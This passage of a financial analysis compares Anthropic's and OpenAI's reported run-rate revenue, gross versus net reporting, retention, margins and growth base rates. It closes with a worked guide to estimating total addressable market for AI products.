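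The argument for OpenAI's side is that Anthropic doesn't keep the partners' share, so a company that reports net revenue looks smaller than Anthropic even when it earns just as much. The argument for Anthropic's side is that the customer is buying Claude, the rules permit gross reporting, and the partners' share is deducted as a cost in the accounts, so it doesn't inflate a valuation based on profits.

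Reporting Anthropic's revenue net of payments to cloud partners would reduce it by about 8%. KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, a Reuters report, includes an analysis finding that Anthropic pays these partners about 16% of every dollar earned through them, and that such sales were half of its revenue in 2025. A person familiar with the company's finances gave Axios a range of 6% to 10%. On a run rate of $30 billion, an 8% reduction is $2.4 billion, less than a third of the $8 billion Dresser claimed. For the partners' share to reach $8 billion, they would have had to keep 53 cents of every dollar on the $15 billion of sales made through them.

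Dresser was therefore right that the method raises Anthropic's figure, but the reported $8 billion looks much too high. The memo may have included other objections that explain part of it. Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds* observed that the metric was easy to attack because private companies' methods were opaque, and in April there was no prospectus to check the claim against.

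### How OpenAI's revenue fell by $20 billion in a day

Less than six months later, OpenAI was grossing up its own revenue. In late September, news outlets reported that its run rate was approaching $70 billion, citing information the company had given investors. On October 8 the Financial Times reported that documents shared with OpenAI's backers showed annualized revenue of close to $50 billion as of the end of September. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that the higher number was an attempt to "gross up" OpenAI's revenue because investors wanted to compare it directly with Anthropic's. Mills adds that both companies comply with US accounting rules.

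Some outlets had reported $68 billion instead of $70 billion. *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026) cites an anonymous source who said that the $68 billion included gross revenue from OpenAI's partners and that the $50 billion was net.

OpenAI's shares don't trade on an exchange, so the news affected the share prices of companies that supply the AI industry. Wheatley reports that the Nasdaq index fell 1.25% that day, its worst performance since mid-August. Oracle, which has contracts with OpenAI worth billions of dollars, fell 5.5%. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, fell 8%, and the chipmaker Nvidia fell 2.9%. The market was already down before the Financial Times published its report and fell faster afterward, so the report probably caused much of the fall but not all of it.

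If the explanation is right, OpenAI was collecting as much money on October 8 as it had the day before, but investors still had reasons to lower their estimates. Anyone who compared the $70 billion directly with the early September figure of just over $40 billion would have thought sales had grown about 70% in a month. OpenAI was also in talks to raise money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*. That is 20 times $70 billion but 28 times $50 billion, so an investor willing to pay only 20 times net revenue would have valued the company at $1 trillion.

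The explanation comes from unnamed people, and OpenAI did not respond to Reuters' request for comment. If OpenAI keeps 20 cents of each dollar of sales through partners, a $20 billion gap implies about $25 billion a year of these sales, of which it counts $5 billion. That would be more than a third of everything customers spend on its products, which is high but possible. The reports also disagree about who the partners are. Reuters mentions Amazon's and Google's cloud services, while Hürriyet Daily News, citing CNBC, mentions companies like Nvidia, which mainly sells chips.

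OpenAI's reported revenue supports the lower figure. According to Reuters, the company had revenue of $6.7 billion in the second quarter, or $26.8 billion annualized. It told investors that its run rate grew 77% during the third quarter. If the run rate ended the quarter just under $50 billion, it was about $28 billion at the end of June, which is consistent with a second-quarter average of $26.8 billion.

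The mismatch can also make revenue appear to fall when it hasn't. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that the run rate was unchanged from two months earlier and that the quarter was running nearly 20% below the company's internal projections. A reader who remembered the $70 billion would conclude that sales had fallen by more than a quarter, when they had been flat. Flat sales are still a serious problem for a company whose price depends on fast growth. By early December, OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion, about 25 times its net run rate.

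### Checking Anthropic's run rate against its accounts

Anthropic's prospectus both defines run-rate revenue and uses it. The version filed on November 2 left the figure for October 31 blank, as Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, noted at the time. An amendment on November 10 filled in about $81 billion. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run*, gives the formula:

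run-rate revenue = usage fees of the last 28 days × 13 + monthly subscription fees × 12

A company with $100 million of usage fees in 28 days and $50 million a month of subscriptions would have a run rate of $1.9 billion, made up of $1.3 billion of usage fees (13 × $100 million) and $0.6 billion of subscriptions (12 × $50 million). The 28-day window is sensible because it always contains four of each weekday, and 13 windows make 364 days, whereas multiplying a 31-day month by 12 counts 372 days of usage. A one-day spike also has much less effect than it would if a single day's revenue, such as Cyber Monday's, were annualized, but a strong four weeks still raises the whole figure.

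Anthropic cautions in the filing that run-rate revenue does not replace recognized revenue and is not a forecast. It also says that holidays can affect the figure, and that it may include revenue from customers later found to have broken the usage policies. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic calculates the figure from internal data that no outside party has verified.

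A Reuters Breakingviews column had given the same formula months earlier, citing an unnamed source, and the software developer and blogger Willison (2026) quoted it on May 31. This suggests that Anthropic calculated its May, July and October figures in the same way, which makes it reasonable to compare them with each other and with the accounts.

The accounts give revenue of $16.286 billion for the first half of 2026 and $33.242 billion for the first nine months. Third-quarter revenue was therefore $16.956 billion, or $67.8 billion annualized. The table shows each quarter next to the run rates reported for dates in or near it, in billions of dollars.

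| 2026 | Recognized revenue | Recognized revenue × 4 | Reported run rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 4.73 | 18.9 | 14 (February), 19 (March) |
| April to June | 11.56 | 46.2 | 30 (early April), 47 (late May) |
| July to September | 16.96 | 67.8 | over 65 (July), about 71 (September 30) |

Comparing a run rate with revenue from the quarter that just ended can make a fast-growing company look like it is exaggerating. In early April, Anthropic's new run rate was $30 billion, more than 50% above its annualized first-quarter revenue of $18.9 billion. But the run rate measured the pace around the end of March, while the quarter's average included January, when the company was much smaller. This gap widens as growth gets faster. If revenue grows 10% a month, the last month of a quarter annualizes to about 10% more than the whole quarter does. At 35% a month, roughly Anthropic's growth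 rate in the spring, the difference is about 31%.

A fair comparison uses the quarter whose midpoint falls within the weeks the run rate covers. The $47 billion run rate reported in late May covers roughly the previous four weeks, which include the midpoint of the second quarter in mid-May. Revenue for that quarter annualizes to $46.2 billion, so the run rate was within 2% of the accounts.

For the third quarter, we assume annual run rates of $65 billion in July, $71 billion in September and the midpoint, $68 billion, in August. Dividing each by 12 and adding the results gives $17.0 billion, against recognized revenue of $16.96 billion. The match is a little weaker than it looks, because the September figure is Ehsan's calculation and Anthropic said only that July was "over" $65 billion.

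The accounts therefore confirm the level of Anthropic's sales. They also help to choose between the two multiples for the May funding round, which valued the company at 20.5 times its run rate and 51 times its annualized first-quarter revenue. The valuation was 20.9 times annualized second-quarter revenue, so investors who relied on the run rate had a figure that was about right.

This check is limited by the nine-month statements, which follow accounting rules but, as Rijo notes, are unaudited. It also can't show the effect of gross versus net reporting, because Anthropic counts its partners' share in both the run rate and recognized revenue. A buyer who prefers net figures should subtract about 8% from both.

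### The level is not the growth rate

Confirming a company's level of revenue does not show that growth will continue at its earlier pace, and Anthropic's did not. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that revenue grew about 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. At the second quarter's pace, third-quarter revenue would have been $28 billion instead of $17 billion. The dollar increase also shrank, from $6.8 billion in the second quarter to $5.4 billion in the third. Price cuts on new models and contract discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, but even without them growth would have been only about 52%.

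Growth within those months was more uneven than quarterly averages show. The run rate rose by about 38% from late May to July, by at most 9% from July to the end of September, and by 14% in October alone. Annualizing October's growth would give a very different annual growth rate from annualizing August's. Anthropic warns in the filing that run-rate growth will slow, possibly sharply.

Forecasts that start from the same filing can end up far apart. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, an investment newsletter by Cape Fear Advisors (2026), put next year's revenue at $193 billion or more using any of the growth rates it measured from the filing, but at about $82 billion if the third quarter's slowdown continued. It was published before Anthropic disclosed its October run rate of $81 billion. Given that figure, the low forecast would require growth to stop almost immediately. That is pessimistic, but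 OpenAI's run rate did stop growing for two months that autumn.

The fourth-quarter accounts will allow another check. Sources told Reuters that Anthropic would reach annualized revenue of $100 billion by the end of the year. Fourth-quarter revenue would be about $20 billion if the annualized rate stayed at October's $81 billion, and about $22.5 billion if it climbed steadily to $100 billion. Recognized revenue near the lower figure would mean that October was a good month rather than the start of another acceleration.

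### Putting two companies on the same basis

It helps to compare run rates from the same date, since AI revenue can move by 14% in a month. The most recent published run rates are $81 billion for Anthropic and $50 billion for OpenAI, a gap of $31 billion. At the end of September, OpenAI's run rate was $50 billion and Anthropic's was about $71 billion, a gap of about $21 billion. OpenAI's was still $50 billion at the end of November, but Anthropic has not published a figure for that date.

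The next adjustment, shown in the table, is for whether revenue is reported gross or net. Reporting Anthropic's revenue net lowers its run rate by 8%. For OpenAI, investors saw the gross figure in September.

| Run rate, billions of dollars | Anthropic | OpenAI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest published figures | 81 | 50 | 31 |
| Both at the end of September | 71 | 50 | 21 |
| End of September, both net | 65 | 50 | 15 |
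| End of September, both gross | 71 | 68 to 70 | 1 to 3 |

The two companies were almost level at the end of September on gross figures, which count everything customers spend, but Anthropic was about 30% ahead on net figures, which count only what the companies keep. Gross figures are useful for judging demand for each company's models. Net figures are a better basis for a revenue multiple because shareholders have no claim on the partners' share.

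Even the net figures aren't fully comparable. A partner that keeps 80 cents of each dollar is probably also paying for the computing, whereas one that keeps 16 cents probably isn't. If so, a dollar of OpenAI's partner revenue costs it much less to deliver than a dollar of Anthropic's. Comparing gross profit would largely remove this difference, once the partners' share is moved from selling costs to the cost of delivery. That requires accounts from both companies, and OpenAI has not yet made a prospectus public.

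The last adjustment is for differences in what the companies sell. Patience estimates that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses. OpenAI has a large consumer subscription business, along with an advertising business whose run rate was about $2 billion before the holidays. Subtracting the ads from OpenAI's November figure leaves about $48 billion, but that still combines consumer subscriptions with sales to companies. Comparing business sales fairly requires OpenAI's enterprise run rate. Wheatley reports that OpenAI told investors this had grown 107% during the third quarter, but we can't calculate its size without a starting figure.

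## How to judge whether the revenue will last, and what it says about returns

Anthropic's run rate matched its accounts, but an investor who pays 20 times revenue is buying many years of future sales, mostly to customers who are free to leave. The most useful evidence on whether they will stay is retention, the share of earlier customers' spending that is still there a year later. Analysts calculate it in two ways, both of which follow only the customers who were paying a year ago:

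gross retention = (opening spending − downgrades − cancellations) ÷ opening spending

net retention = (opening spending + upgrades − downgrades − cancellations) ÷ opening spending

Gross retention can't exceed 100% because it ignores increases in customers' spending, but net retention includes them and can. Suppose a startup had five insurers as customers a year ago, with yearly spending measured in thousands of dollars.

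| Insurer | A year ago | Now | Counted in gross retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 700 | 400 |
| B | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| C | 150 | 90 | 90 |
| D | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 50 | 110 | 50 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,200 | 840 |

Net retention is 120% and gross retention is 84%. Neither figure includes an insurer that signed up six months ago. The 120% depends heavily on insurer A. Revenue from the other four fell from $600,000 to $500,000, a net retention of 83%. A founder would quote the 120%, so it is worth asking for gross retention and for net retention without the largest customer.

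Small differences in yearly retention compound. The next table shows three companies that each start with ARR of $10 million. The last column adds $3 million of new sales each year, assuming new customers stay at the same rate as old ones.

| Net retention | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 3 years, with new sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $6.0 million | $3.6 million | $2.2 million | $8.0 million |
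| 90% | $9.0 million | $8.1 million | $7.3 million | $15.4 million |
| 120% | $12.0 million | $14.4 million | $17.3 million | $28.2 million |

Without new sales, the third company ends up with eight times the revenue of the first. The first shrinks even with $3 million of new sales a year, because it needs $4 million to keep revenue level. Retention is rarely this constant in practice. Customers who were only experimenting tend to leave in the first year, and the rest are more likely to stay, so a startup that keeps 60% in year one and 85% after that would have $4.3 million left after three years instead of $2.2 million. Retention by customer age is therefore more useful than a single average, if the company will provide it.

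### Retention of AI products

ChartMogul, which sells software for tracking subscriptions, published figures in 2025 on companies whose product is built around AI. Their typical gross retention was about 40% and net retention about 48%. At that net retention, about 11% of today's revenue would be left after three years. Gross retention was about 23% for products costing less than $50 a month and about 70% for those above $250 a month. ChartMogul benefits when founders worry about losing customers. Its clients are mostly small software firms, so its figures are a poor guide to large business contracts, but they are a reasonable warning about cheap AI subscriptions.

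Anthropic is at the other extreme. *Anthropic*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, cites a net retention of about 900% from the prospectus, meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending nine times as much. Revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was about 13 times that of a year earlier. If the two figures cover comparable customers and periods, roughly 70% of Anthropic's sales came from customers who were already paying in 2025.

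A rate like that can't be projected forward. Another year at 900% would turn October's run rate of $81 billion into $729 billion, even without new customers. The rate also doesn't show how many customers left. If ten customers spent $1 each, nine quit and the tenth raised its spending to $90, net retention would also be 900%, but gross retention would be 10%. The rate is so high mainly because most of these accounts were small in 2025, when companies were still trying out AI agents that write software.

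In *Anthropic*, a June note for the data firm PitchBook, Rolfes (2026) estimated net retention at 140% and thought 170% was the upper limit. The disclosed figure was several times higher than the estimate, which is a reason to put less weight on outside estimates of private companies' retention. Rolfes also pointed out a problem that still applies to the disclosed figure. Because Anthropic reports cloud sales gross, a customer's spending can hold steady while the company's share of it falls. If a customer that pays $100 directly moves to a cloud provider that keeps $16, reported retention is 100%, but Anthropic receives only $84.

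### Who is paying, and what they have promised

A company with good average retention can still depend heavily on a few buyers. No customer accounted for more than 10% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, but the five largest together made up about 25%, or roughly $8.3 billion. Sacra reports that customers outside the top five generated 79% of third-quarter revenue, so the top five's share fell to 21%, from an implied 29% or so in the first half.

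Below them, more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the year to September, and together they accounted for 74% of revenue. About 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest. Parekh puts the number of $100,000 customers a year earlier at just over 950. So the revenue is spread fairly widely for a company this young, though much of it comes from customers who have spent at that level for only a year.

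Large customers can also be rivals. Spellbook, the legal AI startup whose founder started the public argument about ARR in April, buys AI models to run its product. According to a Forbes report that Sacra cites, Spellbook moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic released a competing legal product. Every new market that Anthropic enters gives some existing customers a reason to move their spending elsewhere.

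Fried (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* that nearly 50% of first-half revenue came through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, up from 11% in 2023, according to Parekh. All three companies own shares in Anthropic, supply its computing power and sell competing models. Most of this revenue is probably ordinary demand, because an insurer that buys Claude through Amazon is spending its own money. The risk is that Anthropic depends on three companies that could promote their own models to the same insurer.

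Purchases that an investor makes for its own use deserve more suspicion. If an investor owns a tenth of an AI company that other investors value at 20 times revenue, buying an extra $1 billion a year of the company's services raises the valuation by $20 billion and the investor's stake by $2 billion. The investor comes out ahead on paper even if it has no use for what it bought. Nobody has shown that Anthropic's investors bought its services for this reason, and they have real uses for AI models. The sensible precaution is to value the company on sales to customers that own none of it. Rolfes estimated in June that Amazon and Google might account for 15% to 30% of Anthropic's revenue, but that estimate may mix their own purchases with sales they pass on.

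Anthropic may lose some of its revenue by enforcing its own rules. Fried reports that 5% to 7% of nine-month revenue, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers who broke the company's policies or terms of service. Some outside experts think many of these customers were querying Claude on a huge scale to train rival models.

The last check is how much future revenue is under contract. Usage fees made up 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months, and many customers who pay by usage have not committed to any future spending. Anthropic's remaining performance obligations (contracted revenue not yet earned) were $13.8 billion at the end of September, according to Sacra. That is about ten weeks of revenue at September's annual run rate of about $71 billion. These obligations grew 28% over the quarter, while revenue grew 47%. Companies may leave contracts of a year or less out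 of this figure, so the true coverage could be better. Still, the $13.8 billion is small compared with the $69.8 billion Anthropic owes for computing and leases in the twelve months from September 30, which is about a full year of revenue at September's pace.

Customers have a good reason not to commit to one AI company for years. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), Michael Levine, the finance chief of the crypto company Fireblocks, says "you can't make a three- or five-year bet in this space" because a competitor can leap ahead. Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter may be an example. Mowshowitz links it to customers' dislike of several Claude models and to a strong release from OpenAI, although seasonal factors may also have contributed. Customers look very likely to keep buying AI, but it is less certain that they will keep buying it from the same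 company.

### What it costs to serve each dollar of revenue

Even lasting revenue is worth less if it costs more to deliver. Traditional software firms often have gross margins of about 70%, while an AI company's computing costs rise with every request.

Anthropic's prospectus seemed to resolve this worry. According to Parekh's breakdown, for every $100 of revenue in the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $14.60 on delivering the service, about $60 on research and development, $23 on sales and marketing and $6 on administration, for an operating loss of about $4. The delivery cost implies a gross margin of 85%, higher than at most software companies. A year earlier, delivery cost $88 for every $100 of revenue. Palazzolo, in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, treated the margin as an answer to those who doubted the business.

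The 85% gross margin counts only the computing that serves paying customers. Computing for free users and the cloud providers' fees are counted under sales and marketing, and the cost of training models under research. According to Parekh, some analysts put a gross margin that includes more of these costs in the low 60s. After all computing and infrastructure costs, including training, about 52% of revenue was left in the second quarter and 42% in the third. Sacra reports that Anthropic blamed most of the third-quarter decline on $5 billion of expensive short-term computing, bought to fill gaps in its capacity.

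Whether to count training as a cost of current revenue depends on how long models keep selling. A drug company could stop its research and still sell its current products for years, but AI models become outdated much faster. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in charts*, found that more than 80% of revenue came from models no more than six months old. That figure overstates how quickly revenue would vanish without new models, because some of those customers would have stayed on an older model if nothing newer had come out. But rivals would keep releasing models, so a large part of training spending looks like a cost of keeping existing customers.

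The choice of margin changes what a dollar of revenue is worth. Take a software firm with a 70% gross margin that investors value at 10 times revenue, which is $14.29 for each dollar of gross profit. Paying the same price per dollar left over gives these multiples for Anthropic:

| Costs subtracted from revenue | Left from each $100 | Equivalent revenue multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers (first half) | $85 | 12.1 |
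| Also free users and cloud partners' fees (analysts' estimate) | about $62 | 8.9 |
| All computing, with training (second quarter) | $52 | 7.4 |
| All computing, with training (third quarter) | $42 | 6.0 |

The last two rows are harsh on the AI company because they subtract its training costs but not the software firm's research costs. They are still a useful lower limit. The first row is comparable with a software firm's margin only if the analyst has reclassified similar costs in both sets of accounts.

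Falling token prices put pressure on both revenue and margin. Exponential View's *The State of the AI Economy* estimates that each 10% price cut raises usage by 12% to 18%. Revenue would then rise by about 1% to 6%, but the seller would have to process 12% to 18% more tokens, so profit grows only if the cost of each token falls too. Morningstar reports a larger rise in usage at Vercel, a company that helps developers build websites and resells Claude. In July, the average price per token there fell 13.6%, while volume rose 59% and spending rose 37%. Some of that growth would probably have happened without the lower price.

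### How long fast growth lasts

Retention and margins describe a company now, but its price depends on growth many years ahead. The best-known study of how long growth lasts is *The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates* (2003) by the finance professors Louis Chan, Jason Karceski and Josef Lakonishok. Using accounts of US listed companies from 1951 to 1998, they counted how often a company grew faster than the median for several years running. By chance alone, one company in 32, or about 3%, would do so five years in a row. They found no persistence in long-term profit growth beyond chance, though sales growth lasted somewhat longer. Analysts' long-term forecasts were too optimistic, and high share prices only weakly predicted which companies would grow.

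*The Base Rate Book* (2016), by Michael Mauboussin, Dan Callahan and Darius Majd of Credit Suisse, takes a similar approach. A base rate is how often something has happened in a large group of comparable cases. The book covers sales growth since 1950 for companies grouped by starting size. Growth in one period was a weak guide to growth in the next, and larger companies grew more slowly and were less likely to grow very fast. OpenAI's 2025 plan to raise revenue from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $145 billion in 2029 required growth of about 108% a year, which no listed company of that starting size in the historical record had achieved. Rolfes similarly argues that Anthropic's May valuation required growth of at least 62% a year to 2030, a pace no software company has sustained at that scale.

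Base rates help correct excitement about one company because they include companies that looked just as promising and then stalled. They are less useful when the company differs from the group in a way that matters. Defenders of AI valuations argue, with evidence, that AI companies now differ in this way.

### Forecasts that were too low

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion of annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies reached $100 billion by July. Brookhart, Huang and Patel (2026), in *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*, also put the total at about $100 billion that month. Their publisher, SemiAnalysis, sells its research to investors.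 Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, projected that the largest AI company would have revenue of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion.

OpenAI has also grown faster than the plan that looked so improbable. Growth of 108% a year would have given it about $16 billion of revenue in 2026, but its run rate was close to $50 billion by the end of September. In *17 predictions for AI in 2026*, Lee gave 80% odds that both companies would hit their 2026 revenue goals, and OpenAI's was $30 billion. OpenAI had $6.7 billion of revenue in the second quarter and perhaps $10 billion in the third. If the run rate holds, the fourth quarter would add about $12.5 billion, for a total of around $29 billion before counting the first quarter.

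Forecasts of suppliers' sales were also too low. Creative Strategies' *In 2023-2024 We Weren't Bullish Enough*, an analyst firm's review of its own work, compares its current estimate of AI chip sales in 2027, $720 billion, with an old estimate of $125 billion.

This is strong evidence against valuing these companies in early 2025 by assuming average growth. Superforecasters named Anthropic and OpenAI before the growth happened, so the result doesn't come only from picking winners afterward. But it covers 18 months, while the studies of growth mostly cover five or ten years. A company can beat every forecast for two years and then slow down, as one would expect from the base rates.

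Revenue forecasts may also have started to run too high. Todd's median forecast for the leading AI companies was $225 billion of revenue by the end of 2026, and he says it may prove too high. The latest run rates for Anthropic and OpenAI add up to $131 billion, or $150 billion if Anthropic reaches $100 billion by the end of December. Other companies may count toward his total, but they would have to supply the remaining $75 billion. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts of AI test scores for 2025 were mostly close. On a set of very hard mathematics problems, forecasters expected 40% and the best model scored 40.7%. Test scores aren't revenue, but this weakens the idea that people always underestimate AI.

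The fair way to combine the two kinds of evidence is to start from the revenue already achieved and apply the base rates from there. Past growth has made the companies far larger, but it is much weaker evidence that they will grow as fast over the next several years.

### Returns on shares bought at high revenue multiples

Even a correct forecast of growth doesn't guarantee a good return, because buyers may already have paid for that growth. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, was worth close to 30 times its yearly sales in March 2000. Its revenue roughly tripled over the next 25 years, from $18.9 billion to $56.7 billion, but its shares did not close above their 2000 peak until December 2025. Facebook, the usual counterexample, went public in 2012 at about 28 times the previous year's sales, and its shares had roughly doubled three years later. Its revenue grew fast enough to bring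 the multiple down while the price rose.

The most widely used record of US share offerings comes from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida who has tracked them since the 1980s. His 1991 study followed 1,526 companies that went public between 1975 and 1984. Investors who bought at the end of the first day of trading made about 34% over three years, against about 62% on similar listed companies. Young companies and those that listed in busy years did worst. Ritter thought this was consistent with periodic overoptimism about young growth companies.

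In his later tables, which cover offerings since 1980, companies with yearly sales below about $100 million trailed the market by a wide margin over the following three years, while those with higher sales came much closer to matching it. This is mildly encouraging for Anthropic and any other AI company that lists with billions in revenue, but not for a startup that hopes to list at a high multiple of very little revenue.

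Past price-to-sales ratios are a limited guide to returns for companies with billions of dollars of sales. The median technology company that went public in 1999 sold its shares at about 26 times sales, and in 2000 at about 32 times. The Nasdaq then lost more than three quarters of its value by October 2002. But the median company in that group had only around $12 million of sales, so the crash is mainly evidence about tiny firms, and all of them were hit by the same collapse. Companies with billions of dollars of sales have rarely listed at such multiples, so there are too few cases to calculate a reliable average.

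In a related study not based on public offerings, Josef Lakonishok, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny (1994) sorted US shares from 1968 to 1990 by past sales growth and by price relative to cash flow. Shares with slow past growth and low prices beat expensive, fast-growing ones by roughly ten percentage points a year. This is closer to the question an investor in AI companies faces because it tests growth and price together, but few companies in that period grew nearly as fast as Anthropic.

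No well-known study sorts companies by the ARR they disclosed and then compares their share returns. Such a study would be hard to do because most startups that publish ARR have no traded shares, they define it in different ways, and the ones that fail stop publishing it. AI run rates also have too short a history. Anthropic's was $9 billion at the end of 2025, and the company earned $33.2 billion in the next nine months, so the run rate was far too low as a forecast. Cases like this are easy to find among successful companies, so a proper test would also need the announcements of companies that later shrank.

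Until that exists, an investor has to rely on assumptions, and small changes in them can greatly change the estimated return. Cape Fear Advisors used its two forecasts of Anthropic's revenue next year to estimate returns for a buyer at a $2 trillion valuation. It assumed that revenue would then grow at the best ten-year pace that Alphabet, Google's parent company, achieved starting from $60 billion in sales. With $82 billion in revenue next year, the buyer would earn between 2.2% and 4.5% a year over ten years, less than the roughly 5% on US government bonds. With $193 billion, the buyer would earn between 11.4% and 13.9% a year, but revenue next year would have to average more than twice October's pace.

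## How to build a market size estimate and take one apart

A company can't keep multiplying its sales after it runs out of customers, so a forecast of fast growth needs an upper limit. Total addressable market (TAM) is supposed to provide one. Nobody can observe a TAM, so companies calculate it by multiplying several numbers, some measured and some guessed. You can check an estimate by writing out the multiplication and finding the guesses.

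### Three ways to size a market

The invented claims startup, which sells insurers an AI tool for reading claims, could size its market in three ways. Its 60 customers pay an average of $120,000 a year, so its ARR is $7.2 million.

A top-down estimate takes a share of an industry total. If insurers spend $300 billion a year on technology, a tenth of it on claims and a fifth of that on reading documents, the market is $6 billion. Anyone can produce such a figure in an hour from research reports, but the percentages are often guesses.

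A bottom-up estimate multiplies customers by price. If 4,000 insurers are large enough to need a startup's tool and each would pay $120,000, the market is $480 million. An investor can check the number of customers against a list of insurers and the price against the startup's invoices.

An estimate by value created starts with how much the product saves its customers. Suppose insurers employ 500,000 people to read claims at $50,000 each, or $25 billion in all. If the product saves a fifth of their time, it saves insurers $5 billion, and if sellers can charge a fifth of that, the market is $1 billion.

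Comparing these results is more useful than averaging them. The top-down figure of $6 billion is more than the whole $5 billion saving, so insurers would lose money by spending that much. The figure probably includes hardware and systems that the tool doesn't replace. The gap between $480 million and $1 billion is less worrying. The startup may be charging less than the tool is worth, or much of the work may be done at insurers too small to buy it.

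Michael Mauboussin and Dan Callahan (2015) argue in *Total Addressable Market*, a Credit Suisse report, that a company should count only the sales it could make while creating value for its shareholders. This matters more for AI than for ordinary software because every request uses computing power. If an insurer pays $120,000 and uses $150,000 of computing, the AI company loses $30,000, so it should leave that sale out of its market estimate.

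### The part a company can serve and the part it can win

Founders often split the market further. The serviceable available market (SAM) is the part that the company's current product and sales network can reach. The serviceable obtainable market (SOM) is the part the company can realistically expect to win from competitors within a few years. Suppose the claims tool reads only English and meets the rules in only a few countries, which leaves 1,500 insurers. Suppose also that the startup expects to win 15% of them within five years.

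| | Insurers | Yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Whole market (TAM) | 4,000 | $480 million |
| Can serve (SAM) | 1,500 | $180 million |
| Expects to win in five years (SOM) | 225 | $27 million |
| Has now | 60 | $7.2 million |

At 30 times ARR, the startup costs $216 million, which is less than half the $480 million market but eight times the revenue the startup expects to have in five years. An investor who pays that price is relying on higher prices, new countries or a second product, and should ask which of these it is.

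The 15% deserves the closest look, and the startup's own sales record is the best evidence for it. If the startup has pitched to 400 insurers and 60 bought, 15% is a fair guess for the rest, unless the easiest customers bought first.

### Counting wages

Sellers of AI increasingly use wages to estimate the value their products create, because they expect AI to do work and not only help the people doing it. Alex Brunicki of the investment firm Backed VC argues in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’*, that if Claude writes code from start to finish, its market is essentially the labor market for that work.

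Suppose 100 million office workers earn $60,000 each, or $6 trillion in total. A pitch deck that gives $6 trillion as the market size overstates it, because no employer would pay its whole wage bill to a software company. Three reductions turn the wage bill into an estimate of revenue.

| Step | Amount left |
|---|---|
| All wages | $6 trillion |
| AI can do 30% of the work | $1.8 trillion |
| Half of employers adopt it | $900 billion |
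| Sellers keep 20% of the saving | $180 billion |

The resulting market is 3% of the starting figure, but it is still larger than the latest run rates of Anthropic and OpenAI combined ($131 billion).

Doubling any of the inputs doubles the result, so the input we know least about matters most. The next table changes one input at a time, using invented but plausible ranges.

| Input | Range | Resulting market |
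|---|---|---|
| Average wage | $55,000 to $65,000 | $165 billion to $195 billion |
| Work AI can do | 15% to 60% | $90 billion to $360 billion |
| Employers that adopt it | 25% to 90% | $90 billion to $324 billion |
| Sellers' share of the saving | 5% to 50% | $45 billion to $450 billion |

Setting all four inputs low gives about $10 billion, and setting them all high gives about $1.8 trillion. A wage-based estimate can therefore support almost any valuation unless the company defends each input separately.

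The sellers' share has the widest range because it depends on competition. If several companies sell equally good models, customers pay little more than the cost of running them. Brunicki told Nolan that Anthropic's share could come under pressure as companies adopt specialized models built on cheaper open-source systems. *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (Nordhaus, 2004) estimated that innovators kept about 2.2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. On a $900 billion saving, that would be about $20 billion. Nordhaus measured profit beyond a normal return, while the 20% in the example is revenue, so the two aren't directly comparable, but his result still makes a 50% share look very optimistic.

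The wage method can also underestimate the market, because it counts only work that people are already paid to do. For example, an insurer that can afford to have people check one claim in twenty for fraud might use AI to check every claim, but the estimate would include only the wages for checking one in twenty.

### What falling prices do to the estimate

The size of a market in dollars is price multiplied by quantity, and AI prices fall unusually fast. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If the price of a task falls 13-fold and customers buy ten times as many tasks, the market shrinks by 23%.

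In the wage example, sellers charge $20 for work that would have cost an employer $100. After a 13-fold price cut, they would charge about $1.54, and the $180 billion market would shrink to about $14 billion. Customers would surely use more AI at that price, but the amount of office work it could replace is limited. Even if AI did all of that work at every employer, instead of 30% of it at half of them, use would grow less than sevenfold and the market would reach only $92 billion. To return the market to $180 billion, customers would also have to buy a lot of work that nobody pays for today.

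This is harsher than what sellers have experienced so far, because Epoch AI's figure holds quality fixed and many customers spend the savings on a better model. In *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!*, Damodaran predicts that costs will fall for basic AI tools but will be harder to reduce for premium products that do high-end tasks or replace highly paid labor. Reading insurance claims might end up in the first group. Once a cheap model reads them accurately, an insurer has little reason to pay for a better one, and the dollar value of that market falls with the price. Companies may keep paying for the best available model to write software, where a small improvement can save days of work.

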